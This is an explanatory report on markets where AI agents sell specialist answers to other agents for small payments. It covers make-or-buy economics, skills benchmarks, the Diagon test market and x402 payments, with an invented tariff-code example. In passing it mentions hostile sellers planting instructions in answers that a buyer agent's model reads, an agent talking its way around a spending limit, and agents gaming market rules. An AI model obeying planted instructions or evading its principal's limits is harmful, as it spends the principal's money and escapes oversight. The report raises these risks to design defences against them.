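# Markets in which specialised AI agents sell expertise for small payments: feasibility and human oversight

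## What a market of expert AI agents is, and how one trade runs

In a market of expert AI agents, AI programs sell specialist answers to other AI programs, usually for small sums and without a person approving each purchase. A program might buy an answer on a point of tax law, a check of a contract clause, or anything else that another program can produce better or more cheaply. Parts of such a market already exist, and sellers post prices that a program can pay by itself. It is still unclear whether these parts can form a market that serves the people whose money is spent.

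An *AI agent* is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can act, for example by calling tools or spending money. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose money it spends. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare building an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can spell out in advance what the agent should do in every situation, so a gap remains between what people want from it and what it pursues.

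An *expert agent* sells answers or work in one narrow domain, drawing on special training, tools, data or instructions. A *buyer agent* buys them for its principal. One program can hold both roles, as when an expert agent pays for a translation before it answers. A *micro-transaction* is a purchase worth from a fraction of a cent to about a dollar. Its *transaction cost* is what the trade costs beyond the price: finding a seller, deciding, checking the result, paying and settling disputes. With prices this low, the transaction cost can easily exceed the price.

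### Three neighbouring arrangements

Many companies run teams of agents in which a lead agent hands pieces of a job to sub-agents. According to PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026), the parcel carrier UPS cleared 21% of its US-bound packages without human review in March 2025 and 90% by that September. Agents that work for one company on its own parcels share an owner and a budget, so nobody has to advertise, haggle or send an invoice, and the company itself bears the loss from any mistake.

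A person's shopping assistant does trade across that boundary. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues study such consumer agents, which search, negotiate and buy for people. The person will use what the shopping assistant buys and will notice if it is wrong. A buyer agent in an expert market, however, uses the expert's answer in its own work, and its principal may never learn that a purchase took place.

A market of expert AI agents most closely resembles the ordinary paid programming interface, a web address where one program requests data from another for a fee. Normally a developer picks the supplier in advance, opens an account, obtains an access key and pays a bill. Circle, the company that issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, tells sellers how to do without accounts, keys and invoices, so that an agent can buy from a seller it has never dealt with before. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues,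 2025) sets a stricter test, in which a real agent economy coordinates through auctions, bids and negotiation rather than the predefined interfaces that today's platforms use. Much of what is on sale to agents would fall short of that test, because agents buy it without bidding or negotiating. A looser test seems more useful, which is whether the agent chooses the seller at the moment of need or a developer chose it months ahead.

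### The tariff code

In an invented example, an importer in the United States has bought a shipment of plastic filament for 3D printers. The importer's agent is preparing the customs declaration and needs a tariff code. It can buy the code for $0.40 from an agent that specialises in tariff classification.

Tariff codes come from the Harmonized System, a catalogue of traded goods. The World Customs Organization maintains it, and more than 200 customs administrations use it. The first six digits mean the same everywhere; countries add their own, and the United States uses ten in all. The code determines the duty and many of the permits. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write that a wrong code can lead to later duty adjustments, held shipments and civil penalties. They attribute the difficulty of classification to competing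 rules rather than the length of the rulebook, which is a few thousand pages at most. One of their examples is filament made of polylactic acid. A 1.75 mm filament belongs under heading 39.16, plastic monofilaments, because the notes to the plastics chapter put form before material. Classifying it by material would give the defensible but wrong answer of 3907.70, the subheading for polylactic acid.

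Specialised training has improved accuracy on this task, at least with the models of 2025. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) trained an open model on 18,254 US customs rulings and tested it on 200 others. It got all ten digits of the code right 40% of the time, against 25% for OpenAI's general model GPT-5-Thinking. On the six international digits its lead was only two points, 57.5% against 55.5%, so most of its advantage came from the last four digits, which are specific to the US. Both models' scores are too low to satisfy an importer. In *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 632 products from an online marketplace. The best agent scored 46.8%, while experienced human experts reach 95%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results don't show how large the specialist's lead is today.

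### One trade in seven steps

In a single trade, the buying agent notices a gap in its expertise, finds sellers, compares offers, agrees a price, receives the answer, checks it, then pays and records the outcome. Researchers divide this sequence differently. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, uses four stages: discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. *Diagon* (2026), a test market for AI agents, uses an eight-step cycle. It bars agents from doing their own tasks, so it leaves out the first decision an agent would face in real life, which is whether to do the task itself or buy help.

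That decision is whether to buy at all. To make it, the importer's agent has to detect when its own answer is not good enough, and language models are bad at this. A tariff code is a string of digits, and any string looks plausible. Zhang and colleagues report in their tariff study that a model without the actual tariff index readily makes up codes that do not exist, and that models defend wrong codes with fluent reasoning that cites rules. If the agent does not detect its error, no trade happens and a false code goes onto the declaration.

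If the agent does notice, it looks for sellers. The payments survey describes three ways to do this. The agent can read the descriptions that sellers publish of themselves, it can also consider their identity credentials and past conduct, or it can rank sellers by who has paid them before. But self-descriptions are advertisements, and a seller can fake a payment history by paying itself.

A buying agent has to compare more than prices. A real seller, TradePulse's *Global Trade Intelligence API*, lists tariff classification at $0.15 a call, compared with $0.40 in the invented example, but it returns only a six-digit code. An agent that chose by price would save 25 cents and lack the last four digits of the ten-digit code it needs. Stated accuracy can mislead in the same way, because a seller can truthfully quote its accuracy on six-digit codes to a buyer who needs ten digits.

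Next the two sides agree a price. The buyer may accept the posted price or collect bids; in *Diagon*, sellers submit a sealed price with a written proposal. The principal's spending limits should also apply at this step. A limit of one dollar per purchase will stop a $50 mistake but allow any number of useless 40-cent purchases. The buyer also can't easily tell what it is paying for. Yuvraj and Devarakonda put the computing cost of a thousand classifications on their own model at about $0.70, less than a tenth of a cent each, so nearly all of a $0.40 price would have to cover upkeep of the tariff data, a promise to stand behind the answer, or profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that open standards now exist for connecting agents to tools, for payment and for identification, but not for allocating scarce resources, so each market still has to work out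 its own way of choosing sellers and setting prices.

The seller then returns the answer, a ten-digit code beginning 3916, with the note that puts form before material. In other cases the answer comes late, addresses a slightly different question, or never arrives. A less obvious hazard is that the agent had to describe the shipment to get a classification, so the seller has learned something about the importer's business. Another is that the buyer's model will read the answer, so a hostile seller can plant instructions in it.

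The buyer agent can easily check whether the code exists and whether the seller has reported the cited note accurately. It is harder to check whether the code is correct, and even specialists disagree about that. Yang and colleagues had two experts label each product in their benchmark and a senior expert settle disputes. Another expert relabelled a tenth of the products and disagreed on only 2% of them. Yet when Zhang and colleagues audited the 226 products on which their own system differed from those labels at six digits, they concluded that a non-trivial share of the labels may break the classification system's general rules. They had a stake in that finding, and they call it preliminary. But if benchmark labels are open to dispute, a buyer agent with a few seconds and 40 cents will not settle whether a code is correct, though customs may do so after the goods have entered.

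Payment and recording are normally the last steps. Under x402, an open protocol for paying inside a web request, the buyer instead pays before the seller releases the answer, and risks getting nothing. In their payments survey, Zhang and colleagues call the general problem payment–service decoupling, meaning that a payment goes through whatever happens to the service. A good record ties the payment to the request, the answer and the eventual result. The result is the hardest to tie in, because it may be known only after the agent has rated the seller. If the agent rates the seller on the day of the trade, customs may correct the code after the good rating is already public.

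### Where the idea comes from

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) used the middle steps of this sequence to distribute work among networked computers. A machine with a task acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the form a bid must take and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements they have received and bid. The manager awards the contract, and the contractor may split the job and become a manager in turn. Smith's example was a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. The importer could also set a condition for bidding, such as "ten-digit US codes only", which would have removed the $0.15 offer before anyone compared prices. Unlike a market, the contract net has no payments, and its machines have no reason to distrust each other, because they all work on one problem and none gains by claiming a sensor it does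 not have.

Mark Miller and K. Eric Drexler introduced separate owners and payment in their agoric open systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Their 1988 paper *Markets and Computation* describes pieces of software that charge one another for storage, processor time and services, and pass the cost up to the final user with a royalty for the author. The attraction was charging per use, because someone who needs an expensive program three times a year will not buy a copy but might well pay for three uses. The same argument applies to the 40-cent tariff code. Miller and Drexler also recognised that below some size of trade, even the simplest bookkeeping costs more than it is worth. They expected buyers to seek out sellers with good records, because blacklists fail when a cheat can easily take a new name, and they suggested that newcomers post a cash bond.

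Three decades later, Drexler (2019) returned to the theme in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which general ability comes from many specialised services, some of which only coordinate others. Much of his argument concerns safety. A stable product made for one bounded task can be tested extensively before release, which is harder with an all-purpose agent that keeps changing itself.

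Current proposals combine these ideas. In van der Schaar's *The Agent Network*, personal assistants, domain experts and "super-agents" for corporations or health systems find one another and trade services over shared infrastructure. A governance layer would handle compliance and disputes. *EpochX* (2026) describes a marketplace where people and agents can claim a task, split it and offer the parts on the marketplace again. A more cautious variant, the sandbox economy, would keep such trading partly separate from the human economy.

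All of these face the objection that a market of specialists is unnecessary if one general model can do everything. In the auction proposal, Yang and colleagues answer that general models cost too much for routine work and that specialists often outperform them in their own fields. They were writing with GPT-4 in mind, so both claims need to be checked again for each new generation of models.

### Feasibility and accountability

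Buying codes would work for the importer if, over some hundreds of shipments, bought codes led to fewer corrections and delays than the agent's own codes, and the savings covered the 40 cents, the searching and checking, and the occasional bad purchase. For the market as a whole to work, sellers would also have to survive on their fees without subsidy, good sellers would have to outlast bad ones, and trades would have to take place between different owners. A count of payments can't establish this, because a program can pay itself. The market would not work if general models came to classify filament as reliably as any specialist, or if checking a code cost more than buying it.

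People can keep the market accountable if, when customs holds the filament, the importer can trace the false code to one purchase, see which limits the agent was working under, identify the person or company behind the seller, stop further purchases and establish who bears the loss. A log that nobody can act on would not meet this standard, nor would a spending limit that the agent can talk its way around. Human approval of every purchase would easily meet it, but would make the purchases uneconomic, because at a wage of $30 an hour, 48 seconds of someone's attention costs as much as the code.

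## When buying expertise is cheaper than doing the work oneself

The importer's agent can classify the filament itself or pay 40 cents for a code. If it works alone, it pays for its own attempt and the importer bears the cost of an error whenever that attempt is wrong. If it buys, it pays the price and the transaction cost, and the importer bears the cost of an error only when the expert is wrong. Comparing the two averages gives a rule. The agent should buy when

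(expert accuracy − own accuracy) × cost of an error > price + transaction cost − cost of one's own attempt

Suppose the expert is right 96% of the time and the importer's agent 80%, the transaction cost is $0.10, and the agent's own attempt would cost $0.05. These figures, like the price, are invented. Buying then costs $0.45 more than the agent's own attempt and raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, so it pays once an error costs more than $2.81. If the agent spreads the transaction cost over ten questions to the same seller, the threshold falls to $2.25.

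That saving applies only to one-time costs, such as finding and vetting the seller. The agent still has to check each answer, and card or blockchain fees apply to every payment. An agent also often has to attempt a question before it can tell how hard it is, and by then it has already spent the five cents. In that case the threshold is $3.13.

The cost of an error is harder to estimate than the price of the expertise. If customs notices one wrong code in twenty, and each one it notices costs the importer $50, an error costs $2.50 on average and the agent should do the work itself. The rule also counts only what the principal loses, so a wrong code that lowers the duty and escapes notice would count as a gain. An importer that wants lawful declarations therefore has to set the cost of an error by policy rather than let the agent estimate it from past penalties.

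Average accuracy can also mislead. Suppose three quarters of the shipments are easy, and the agent is right on 95% of them and the expert on 98%. The remaining quarter are hard, and the agent is right on 35% of them and the expert on 90%. The averages are still 80% and 96%, but buying is now worthwhile when more than $0.82 is at stake on a hard shipment, or more than $15 on an easy one. An agent that can tell which shipments are hard will buy a quarter as often and keep most of the benefit. The same happens with measured accuracy in the last two rows of the table, which apply the rule to the specialist model that Yuvraj and Devarakonda trained, with GPT-5-Thinking as the buyer.

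| Case, at a net cost of $0.45 per purchase | Own accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Buying pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, all shipments | 80% | 96% | $2.81 |
| Invented example, easy shipments | 95% | 98% | $15.00 |
| Invented example, hard shipments | 35% | 90% | $0.82 |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda, ten digits | 25% | 40% | $3.00 |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda, six digits | 55.5% | 57.5% | $22.50 |

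When errors are expensive, the expert's price hardly matters. If each error costs $100, an expert that is half a percentage point more accurate is already worth paying 40 cents for. But a buyer would struggle to confirm such a small advantage. Even with 100 checked answers each from the expert and the buyer, a measured gap of 16 points has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, and an importer learns the correct code for only some of its shipments.

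### Transaction costs and the make-or-buy decision

The rule answers a small version of a question Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937): why do firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices? He answered that using a market has its own costs, because people have to learn the prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor the results. A firm takes on a task when organising it internally costs less than buying it, and stops growing when the next task would be cheaper to buy.

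Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) explains which trades are expensive to run through a market. Nobody can write a contract that foresees everything, and some partners will exploit the gaps. The danger is greatest when one side has invested in something useful only with that partner. If an importer rebuilt its product records in one expert's format, it would lose that work by switching, so the expert could raise its price. Williamson's argument suggests that an open market suits one-off, standard questions, but that an expert that must first learn the importer's whole product range should be hired on a long contract or brought inside the company.

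Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to shift the boundary between making and buying because the activities on Coase's list are mostly reading, comparing and writing. Agents can gather many quotes at once, and their time costs only the computing they use. Shahidi and colleagues expect the larger effect to come from purchases that nobody would otherwise attempt. No importer would telephone a customs broker to cut the chance of a $3 loss by 16 percentage points, but an agent might make similar purchases thousands of times.

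They also describe two ways in which costs can return. First, when asking takes almost no effort, people ask far more often, as employers found when job applicants began using AI to apply in bulk. Buyers could similarly flood expert agents with requests for quotes, each of which takes computing power to answer. Second, sellers may respond to better-informed buyers by making prices more confusing.

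The models that make buying expertise cheaper also make an agent's own work better. In the tariff example, cutting the transaction cost from ten cents to one lowers the threshold for buying from $2.81 to $2.25. Increasing the agent's own accuracy from 80% to 90% instead raises the threshold to $7.50. Low transaction costs alone will therefore not sustain this market if general models catch up with the experts.

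### What a specialist can offer

In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi told LaMontagne in an interview that people use intermediaries because they may be cheaper, have expertise the buyer lacks, or have done the same kind of deal many more times. Being cheaper is the weakest of these reasons for an agent that sells to other agents. Yuvraj and Devarakonda estimated that a classification on their own model cost about a quarter of a cent less than one on GPT-5-Thinking. That saving matters to a company with millions of parcels, but it cannot justify a price of 40 cents.

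Repetition could be worth much more if the seller learned how customs had ruled on thousands of its codes, because no buyer could find that data. But the buyers would have to report those rulings back, and they have little reason to.

Expertise can come from training, tools or written instructions, and the tariff studies allow a rough comparison of the three. Training had the largest effect. The open model that Yuvraj and Devarakonda started from got about 2% of ten-digit codes right before training on customs rulings and 40% after. But the rulings and the trained model are both public, so a buyer with the hardware could run the model without paying anyone for answers.

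Tools also helped a general model, though by fewer points. On the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 got 29% of ten-digit codes right alone and 46.8% inside an agent program that could search the web. Written advice helped little or not at all. When the researchers gave the best agent the decision rules that human classifiers follow, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, and two other agents gained at most 1.7 points.

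Zhang and colleagues, who include Chinese customs staff, put the rules into the program instead. They split the tariff notes into clauses that admit goods, exclude them or set priorities. Their system then works through six fixed stages, and at one of them a single exclusion clause can rule out a promising heading. It scored 64.2% at six digits on the same benchmark, compared with 62.4% for Yang and colleagues' best general agent. The two systems used different underlying models, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of two points is small for that much specialist work. The importer also gets a record of each stage that cites the relevant notes, which is useful if customs later asks for reasons.

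A larger and more recent comparison comes from medicine. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. One system was OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians. The others were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. The 620 main questions came from physicians who had used OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, and each judge saw questions from their own specialty.

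On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21 points. OpenEvidence had its widest margin, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources. Access to better literature might explain that margin, but the study did not separate the effect of the sources from that of the rest of the product.

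These results call for caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished. On questions from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark, its lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points. Feng and colleagues also discuss a contrary study, in which 12 reviewers at one institution rated general tools above OpenEvidence on several measures. That study's questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT. Each kind of product therefore did well on questions from its own users, so a buyer agent would have to test sellers on its own principal's questions. The margins also can't be used directly in the buying rule, because they record which answer a physician preferred, and the less preferred answer may still have been correct.

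### Written skills

Much of the current work on specialising agents concerns *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent reads when it takes on a certain kind of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by people who knew the field. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, about the same gain as in the invented tariff example. The gain was 28.8 points for tasks in natural science and 9.7 for those in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's training already covers the field.

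Compact skills added 19 points, while exhaustive documentation added less than one. Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed a heavy procedure where the model had a simpler one that worked.

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting. Those agents scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that a model cannot supply the expertise it lacks. Some of the self-written skills were confidently wrong, but the agents also overlooked files they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task.

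Skills compete with sellers of answers, because a buyer that finds the right skill can reuse it without paying for each answer. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills, some of them probably duplicates, but finding the right one is difficult. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 35.4% of the tasks without skills and 55.4% when the researchers told it to load exactly the right ones. It passed 51.2% when it had the right skills but decided for itself which to load, 43.5% when irrelevant skills were mixed in, and 40.1% when it had to search a collection of 34,000 that contained the right ones.

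Search and selection thus lost 15 of the 20 points. This loss is also a transaction cost, although it takes the form of wrong answers rather than money. When the researchers removed the purpose-made skills from the collection, Claude kept a gain of three points, but two weaker models did slightly worse than with no skills because unsuitable instructions misled them. An expert agent that could reliably identify which procedure applied could charge for doing so even if every procedure were free. The buyer would still have to find the expert, however, and could make the same mistakes in choosing it.

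### Will general models absorb the niches?

The most serious objection to this market is that each new general model learns more of the expertise that specialists sell. On Yang and colleagues' tariff benchmark, GPT-4o working alone got 18% of ten-digit codes right, and its successor GPT-5 got 29%. Another gain of that size would erase most of the lead that Yuvraj and Devarakonda's specialist had on their own test.

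Some research on skills also suggests that weaker models benefit more from them. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, skills raised the score of the older GPT-4.1 by 0.405 and that of GPT-5.4 by 0.091. Skills helped little or not at all on subtasks that a model already did well. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which includes models of the GPT-6 generation, the open model gpt-oss-120b drew on six or seven stored skills per prompt, while gpt-6-sol drew on about one for every two prompts. The open model also gained more from better management of the skill library. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a 2026 survey, notes that several studies found larger relative gains for weaker models, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies measured gains in different ways.

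Two studies from October 2026 found instead that stronger models can gain more from skills. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), skills helped in all nine combinations of model and software, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, and the GPT model gained more than the weaker Qwen model in each kind of software. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) suggests that studies disagree because they score work differently. All models gained about equally, between 5.1% and 7.4%, when partly finished work earned credit, but the stronger models gained far more when only complete work counted.

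Expertise can be worth more to a strong buyer than to a weak one, provided it covers something the buyer does not already know. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a skill makes an agent five percentage points more likely to meet each one. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% on each requirement will meet all ten in 60% of tasks instead of 35%. An agent that goes from 60% to 65% will still do so in only about 1%. Assigning a ten-digit tariff code is this kind of task, because one wrong digit makes it a different code.

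*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) describes a way to find what a human-made skill contains that a model would not write itself. The method has the model write ten skills from the topic alone, then marks every item in the human-made skill that none of the ten contains. Every agent tested did better on SkillsBench when given a note with instructions to carry the marked items into its plans. A seller could run the same check on its own product. If a current model writes everything in the product from the topic alone, buyers have no reason to pay for it.

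By that test, selling public, stable expertise looks like a poor long-term business, and most of what a tariff specialist knows is public and stable. Knowledge that changes after a model's training should hold its value somewhat longer. Yuvraj and Devarakonda point out that two chapters of the US tariff hold temporary provisions that change often, but a general agent with a search tool can look those up too. Sellers are safest if they have data that nobody publishes, such as the outcomes of past declarations, or sources that a buyer would need a licence to use. This is a judgement based on the available evidence, as none of these studies followed one specialist product through several generations of general models.

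A buyer can also pay for a better general model instead of an expert. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that the choice of model affected success more than any rewriting of the skills did, and that raising the success rate took a larger, more expensive model. The alternative to paying the expert 40 cents is then paying the extra cost of running the question on that model. Asking GPT-5-Thinking for a tariff code cost a third of a cent in 2025, so a seller charging 40 cents would need to clearly outperform the best general model available, not just the cheap one that the importer's agent runs on.

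### *Diagon*, a market in which every agent must trade

Few experiments have tested whether trade between agents leaves them better off than working alone. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) reports the most complete one, a test market called *Diagon* with 25 agents running on five small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks came from a pool of 234, made up of 47 professional tasks from SkillsBench, 112 data queries and 75 exercises in calling software functions. Each agent started with one dollar and received two tasks in each of 24 rounds.

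An agent had to offer both tasks to the others. The buyer chose among the sealed bids on price, reputation and proposed approach, so the lowest bid did not always win. The winner then hired a temporary worker, which ran on one of three Claude models regardless of the winner's own model. If the task fell into the winner's field, the worker also received skill files, so expertise in *Diagon* depends mostly on which skill files an agent holds.

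The seller always received at least half of the agreed price, and the buyer decided how much of the rest to pay after seeing the work. Both sides' records then showed the share paid, so a buyer who habitually underpaid would become known for it. Every six rounds, the poorest agent dropped out and the richest produced a copy of itself, which inherited its model and skills but had to earn a new reputation.

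The buyer's own income came from a reward attached to each task:

reward = 10 × (reference cost × 5) ÷ pass rate

The reference cost is what a mid-sized Claude model spent on the task without skills, and the pass rate is the share of past attempts that succeeded, so harder tasks paid more. The factor of five represents the value of finished work to a client. The factor of ten represents a contract for a bundle of similar tasks, and it also multiplies the cost of doing the work. A task with a reference cost of four cents and a pass rate of one half would carry a reward of $4 ($0.04 ÷ 0.5 × 5 × 10).

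Over three runs with different random seeds, agents that traded accumulated 3.2 times the wealth of agents that worked alone. However, the comparison favoured trade because, under the paper's formulas, a buyer collected the full reward whatever the quality of the work, whereas an agent working alone received a share equal to its score. The result also depends on a client who values the work at five times its cost.

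The most important result for very small purchases is that, without the factor of ten, contracts for single tasks were not viable and agents went bankrupt. Working out what to bid, whom to hire and how much to pay cost more than a single task brought in. Similarly, the ten-cent transaction cost in the tariff example adds one cent per question when spread over ten questions, but ten cents when there is only one. However, *Diagon*'s procedure is elaborate, and a buyer that accepts a posted price has much less to work out.

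Buyers recognised excellent work and complete failures, but were unsure about anything in between. They underpaid for 14% of the work that was objectively adequate. They also overpaid for bad work, since more than a third of all purchases failed completely and the sellers still received 59% of the price on average. In about 42% of trades, the buyer withheld more than 5% of the price, and this share did not fall over the 24 rounds. Agents with better payment records ended up richer, so reputation carried some information, but it only partly solves the problem of judging advice.

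Liu, Shang and Jin then changed the rules one at a time. When agents could see which model their counterparts ran on, trade between different models fell from 86% to 67% of all trade. Agents dealt more with others running the same model and lost some of the gains from specialisation. Replacing three agents every three rounds, instead of one every six, made every measured outcome worse. Telling agents to be honest increased the number of disputes, apparently because honest buyers object to poor work. The researchers ran each variation only once, so the large effect of revealing the model is more credible than the smaller differences.

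Hiding the model would be awkward in a real market, because an importer tracing a wrong code needs to know who sold it and may well want to know which model produced it. The market could hide the model from buyers before a sale and still record it for later investigation, but *Diagon* did not test that arrangement.

The design has two larger limits. First, small models made all the trading decisions, and stronger ones might judge work better or find new ways to exploit the rules. Second, agents could not do their own tasks, so none of them applied the buying rule. *Diagon* compares mandatory trade with no trade. Given the choice, agents would presumably keep the easy tasks and buy help with the hard ones, which should raise the gain from each trade and leave sellers with fewer customers.

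## How a payment of a few cents is made

The importer's agent has decided to buy a tariff code for $0.40. If it paid by card, most of the money would go on fees. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), Stripe, a large payment processor, charges a standard US rate of 2.9% plus $0.30 for each online card payment. The fee on a 40-cent sale is 31 cents, which leaves the seller nine cents.

The fixed 30 cents makes up nearly all of the card fee on a small payment, and sellers have long avoided paying it on every sale by billing for many purchases at once. If the importer bought 100 codes and paid $40 at the end of the month, the card fee would be $1.46, or about a cent and a half per code. Monthly billing therefore works well between companies that trade often, but it doesn't help an agent that has just found a seller and may never use it again.

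### Fees and attention

The web's engineers expected small payments to become common. Every reply from a web server carries a status code, such as 404 for a missing page, and in 1997 the engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for content that costs money. But according to Visa, fixed card fees made sales under a dollar unprofitable, so websites relied on advertising instead.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, argued in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999) that lower fees would not be enough, because a buyer still has to work out what an item is worth, decide whether to pay and keep track of the spending. For a purchase of a few cents, that effort is a greater burden than the price. The popularity of subscriptions fits his argument, since a subscriber decides only once.

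AI agents remove most of the obstacle that Szabo described. Roberts (2026) writes in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that agents "don't mind haggling" over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents. The principal still has to set a budget, but one budget can cover thousands of purchases.

However, an agent's deliberation costs money, as the bankruptcies in *Diagon* showed. If an agent spends a third of a cent on computing to decide about a 40-cent code, the decision adds less than 1% to the price. For a data lookup that costs a tenth of a cent, the same deliberation would cost more than three times as much as the data. For the cheapest purchases, an agent needs a fixed rule that it can apply without deliberating each time.

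Agents do nothing about the card fee, which is the same whoever the buyer is. Removing that obstacle took new ways of moving money.

### x402, message by message

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, now looks after it. The protocol uses code 402 as intended. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes a forerunner, L402, which did the same with Bitcoin payments.

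x402 can carry many currencies, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that in practice its payments use USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, meaning a token with a pegged value, and it moves on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together.

Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the sequence of messages. For the tariff code, it would run like this:

1. The importer's agent sends the seller an ordinary web request that describes the filament.
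2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and networks it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that signs for its money, signs an authorisation to pay 40 cents. The agent sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a *facilitator*, a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid, but no money moves yet.
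5. The server works out the tariff code and holds it back.
6. The server asks the facilitator for *settlement*, the final transfer of money that completes a payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation, waits for the blockchain to confirm it and reports back.
7. The server sends the tariff code, along with the details of the settlement.

The buyer's side holds the key that signs payments. According to Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets, the signed authorisation names the payer, the payee and the amount, and includes a validity period and a one-time number that prevents reuse. A facilitator therefore cannot raise the amount or redirect the money, and Cloudflare says the facilitator never holds the buyer's funds. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a 2026 security analysis of x402, points out that anyone who obtains the authorisation can submit it, but the money still goes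 to the named seller.

The key itself is a greater danger, because whoever has it can transfer everything in the wallet. A developer can store the key on a private server or have a specialist wallet company keep it and sign on request. In both cases the key should be kept where the language model can't reach it, in case a seller's answer contains planted instructions. It also makes sense to keep only a small balance in the wallet.

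Blockchains charge a network fee for each transaction, but the buyer usually doesn't pay it. On the Hedera network, for example, the facilitator submits the transaction and pays the fee, according to Hedera's *How x402 works*. Coinbase runs a facilitator that checks payments for free and settles the first 1,000 each month without charge. After that, the seller pays a tenth of a cent per blockchain transaction, which is 0.25% of the price of the tariff code. The same charge would be 10% of a one-cent sale and all of a sale at a tenth of a cent.

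### When payment succeeds and delivery fails

A seller's server can crash after settlement but before it sends the answer, and a dishonest seller can keep the money without answering. *A402* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of x402. Nothing in the sequence reverses the transfer, so the seller would have to refund the 40 cents as a new payment.

If the buyer agent receives no answer and retries with a new signature, it may pay twice. A careful agent would first check whether the original payment had settled, then ask the seller for the missing answer.

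Sellers run a risk too, because a wallet that held 40 cents when the facilitator checked it may be empty by the time the payment settles. If the payment fails, a seller that waited for settlement loses only the computing used to produce the answer, but one that delivered early to save time has also handed over the answer without being paid. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces several kinds of security flaw to this separation of checking from settling.

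*A402* proposes making a payment final only if the seller's program has run correctly and the buyer has received the result. The program would run inside a part of a processor that the processor's owner cannot tamper with, and the payment signature would stay incomplete until the exchange went through. This would protect the importer against a seller that vanishes without delivering, but not against bad advice, because a program can run exactly as agreed and still classify the filament under the wrong heading.

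The importer's agent has to store what the buyer asked and what the seller answered, because the blockchain shows the transfer of 40 cents from one address to another but not this exchange. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised by signature.

Even with that record, the importer may not learn who the seller is, because the payment address leads to a key rather than to a person or company. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) sees an advantage of blockchains in letting any program create a pair of keys and start trading without identity papers, but this is a drawback for an importer with a shipment held at customs.

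### Settling many payments together

An agent that makes thousands of very small purchases cannot afford a blockchain transaction for each. Payment companies therefore let the buyer set money aside in advance, so that a seller can accept a signature now and collect the money later.

Circle's *How batched settlement works* describes a prepaid balance. The importer deposits, say, $20 in USDC with a service called Gateway. When the importer's agent signs a 40-cent payment, Gateway checks the signature, locks that amount and credits it to the seller as pending. The seller then delivers immediately. Later, Gateway settles a large batch of payments in a single blockchain transaction.

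Gateway moves only the net amounts. If the tariff agent earns $4 and pays a translation agent $1 in the same batch, its balance rises by $3. Circle says the smallest practical payment is about one cent when each payment settles individually, and a ten-thousandth of a cent in a batch. Buyers and sellers have to trust Gateway to calculate the net amounts correctly. The calculation runs in a sealed computing environment that Circle says its own staff cannot access.

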